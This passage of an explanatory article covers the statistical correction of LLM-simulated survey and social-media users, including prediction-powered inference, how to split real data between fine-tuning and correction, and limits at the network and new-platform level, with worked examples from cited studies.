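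A correction for the whole population can also make the estimate for a subgroup worse. On the food question, the correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups that Krsteski and colleagues checked but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Researchers can instead model how the error varies with users' characteristics, though this takes more real data. The method changes only the final estimate, so the simulated answers stay biased and a platform can't use it to make the agents in its next simulation more realistic.

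*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) covers simulations that researchers use without this correction. Adding simulated respondents narrows the margin of error around the simulator's average, but that average may be wrong. If 8% of real users share a post and 12% of simulated ones do, 10,000 simulated users give an estimate of 12%, plus or minus 0.6 points, which excludes the real figure. With about 250, the margin is four points, just wide enough to include it. The paper uses human data to find how many simulated answers a researcher can use before the interval becomes misleadingly narrow. For yes-or-no questions, it interprets this number as the size of the human sample that the model is worth.

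Accuracy on one question may not carry over to the next. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, found that models contain considerable predictive information about some economic variables and much less about others, so it makes sense to measure the correlation between predictions and human responses in a pilot before planning the main study. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software for this. In its example, the budget is $5,000, each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The recommended design uses 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants instead of 1,000 people, which lowers the standard error by 28%.

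That example uses invented data with correlations of roughly 0.64 and 0.77, about twice what the two studies above imply. But simulated participants cost so little that using them to replace some real ones would still be worthwhile at a correlation of about 0.2. A platform could benefit from this in a large trial. Detecting a fall in sharing from 10% to 9% takes about 13,500 people per condition, and a simulator with a correlation of 0.3 would reduce that number by about 1,200.

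### Training the simulator or correcting it

Researchers can also fine-tune the simulator on real answers, which may raise the correlation between simulated and real answers. But they cannot use the same answers for the correction, so they have to divide the real answers between fine-tuning and correction.

With 1,000 real answers to the food question, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more of them for fine-tuning tended to make the estimates more precise, but also increased the error and made the results less certain.

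*Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (Ye, Zhao and Wang, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with wine ratings. With 10,000 ratings, the best split was about 10% for fine-tuning and 90% for correction. Across budgets of 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, the method needed only about half as many ratings as a plain average to reach the same precision. Using every rating for fine-tuning produced errors two to three times as large as those from simply averaging the ratings.

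Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes a model for being three points too low on every wine, even though the correction would remove that error completely. Ye, Zhao and Wang instead trained the model to make its errors as uniform as possible, which lowered the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42%. Most of this advantage disappeared when they centred the ratings on their average before ordinary training, so that much simpler step may be enough.

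The halved sample is a poor guide to how many fewer real people a study could need if it used simulated users. The model predicted a critic's rating from the same critic's written review, which usually makes clear whether the critic liked the wine. A simulator of social-media users has to predict a reaction that the person has not yet expressed. The researchers also used 10,000 other rated reviews to work out the best split, and did not count these in the budget.

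Training on data from other studies avoids dividing the sample. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes two models fine-tuned on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants. The models predicted the results of new experiments with 26% and 30% less error than GPT-4o. A researcher could start from such a model and keep every new answer for the correction.

### Whole networks and platforms that do not exist

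The correction works for averages over separate people, but cascade size and follower inequality are properties of a whole network. A network of 200 real users therefore provides only one observation of each.

Correcting an estimate of average user behavior does not correct how the simulated network behaves. In the earlier example of reposts that lead to further reposts, simulated cascades averaged 3.3 reposts instead of 2. Subtracting a few percentage points from the estimated sharing rate afterwards does not shorten those cascades. Researchers could change the agents and run the simulation again, but PPI does not guarantee that the new cascades would be right.

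The right behaviour is also difficult to observe. If a platform gives 200 people a new feed and leaves everyone else on the old one, those 200 still read posts by people who are responding to the old feed. The 200 may behave differently once everyone switches.

One solution is to treat each cascade or community as a single observation. If the 198 Twitter cascades used to test OASIS were a random sample of the cascades of interest, they could be used to correct the average size of simulated cascades. Testing a new feed this way would mean introducing it in some separate communities and not in others. Twenty communities would count as 20 observations however many members they had, which is very few for estimating both the error and the best weight.

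A platform that does not exist yet has no users to pair with simulations. Its designers can recruit people to try a prototype, but the correction then applies to a few hundred strangers, who may behave differently once their friends join. Using a correction from an existing platform can make the estimate worse. If the simulator's estimate is three points too high on the old platform and one point too low on the new one, subtracting three points leaves the new estimate four points too low.
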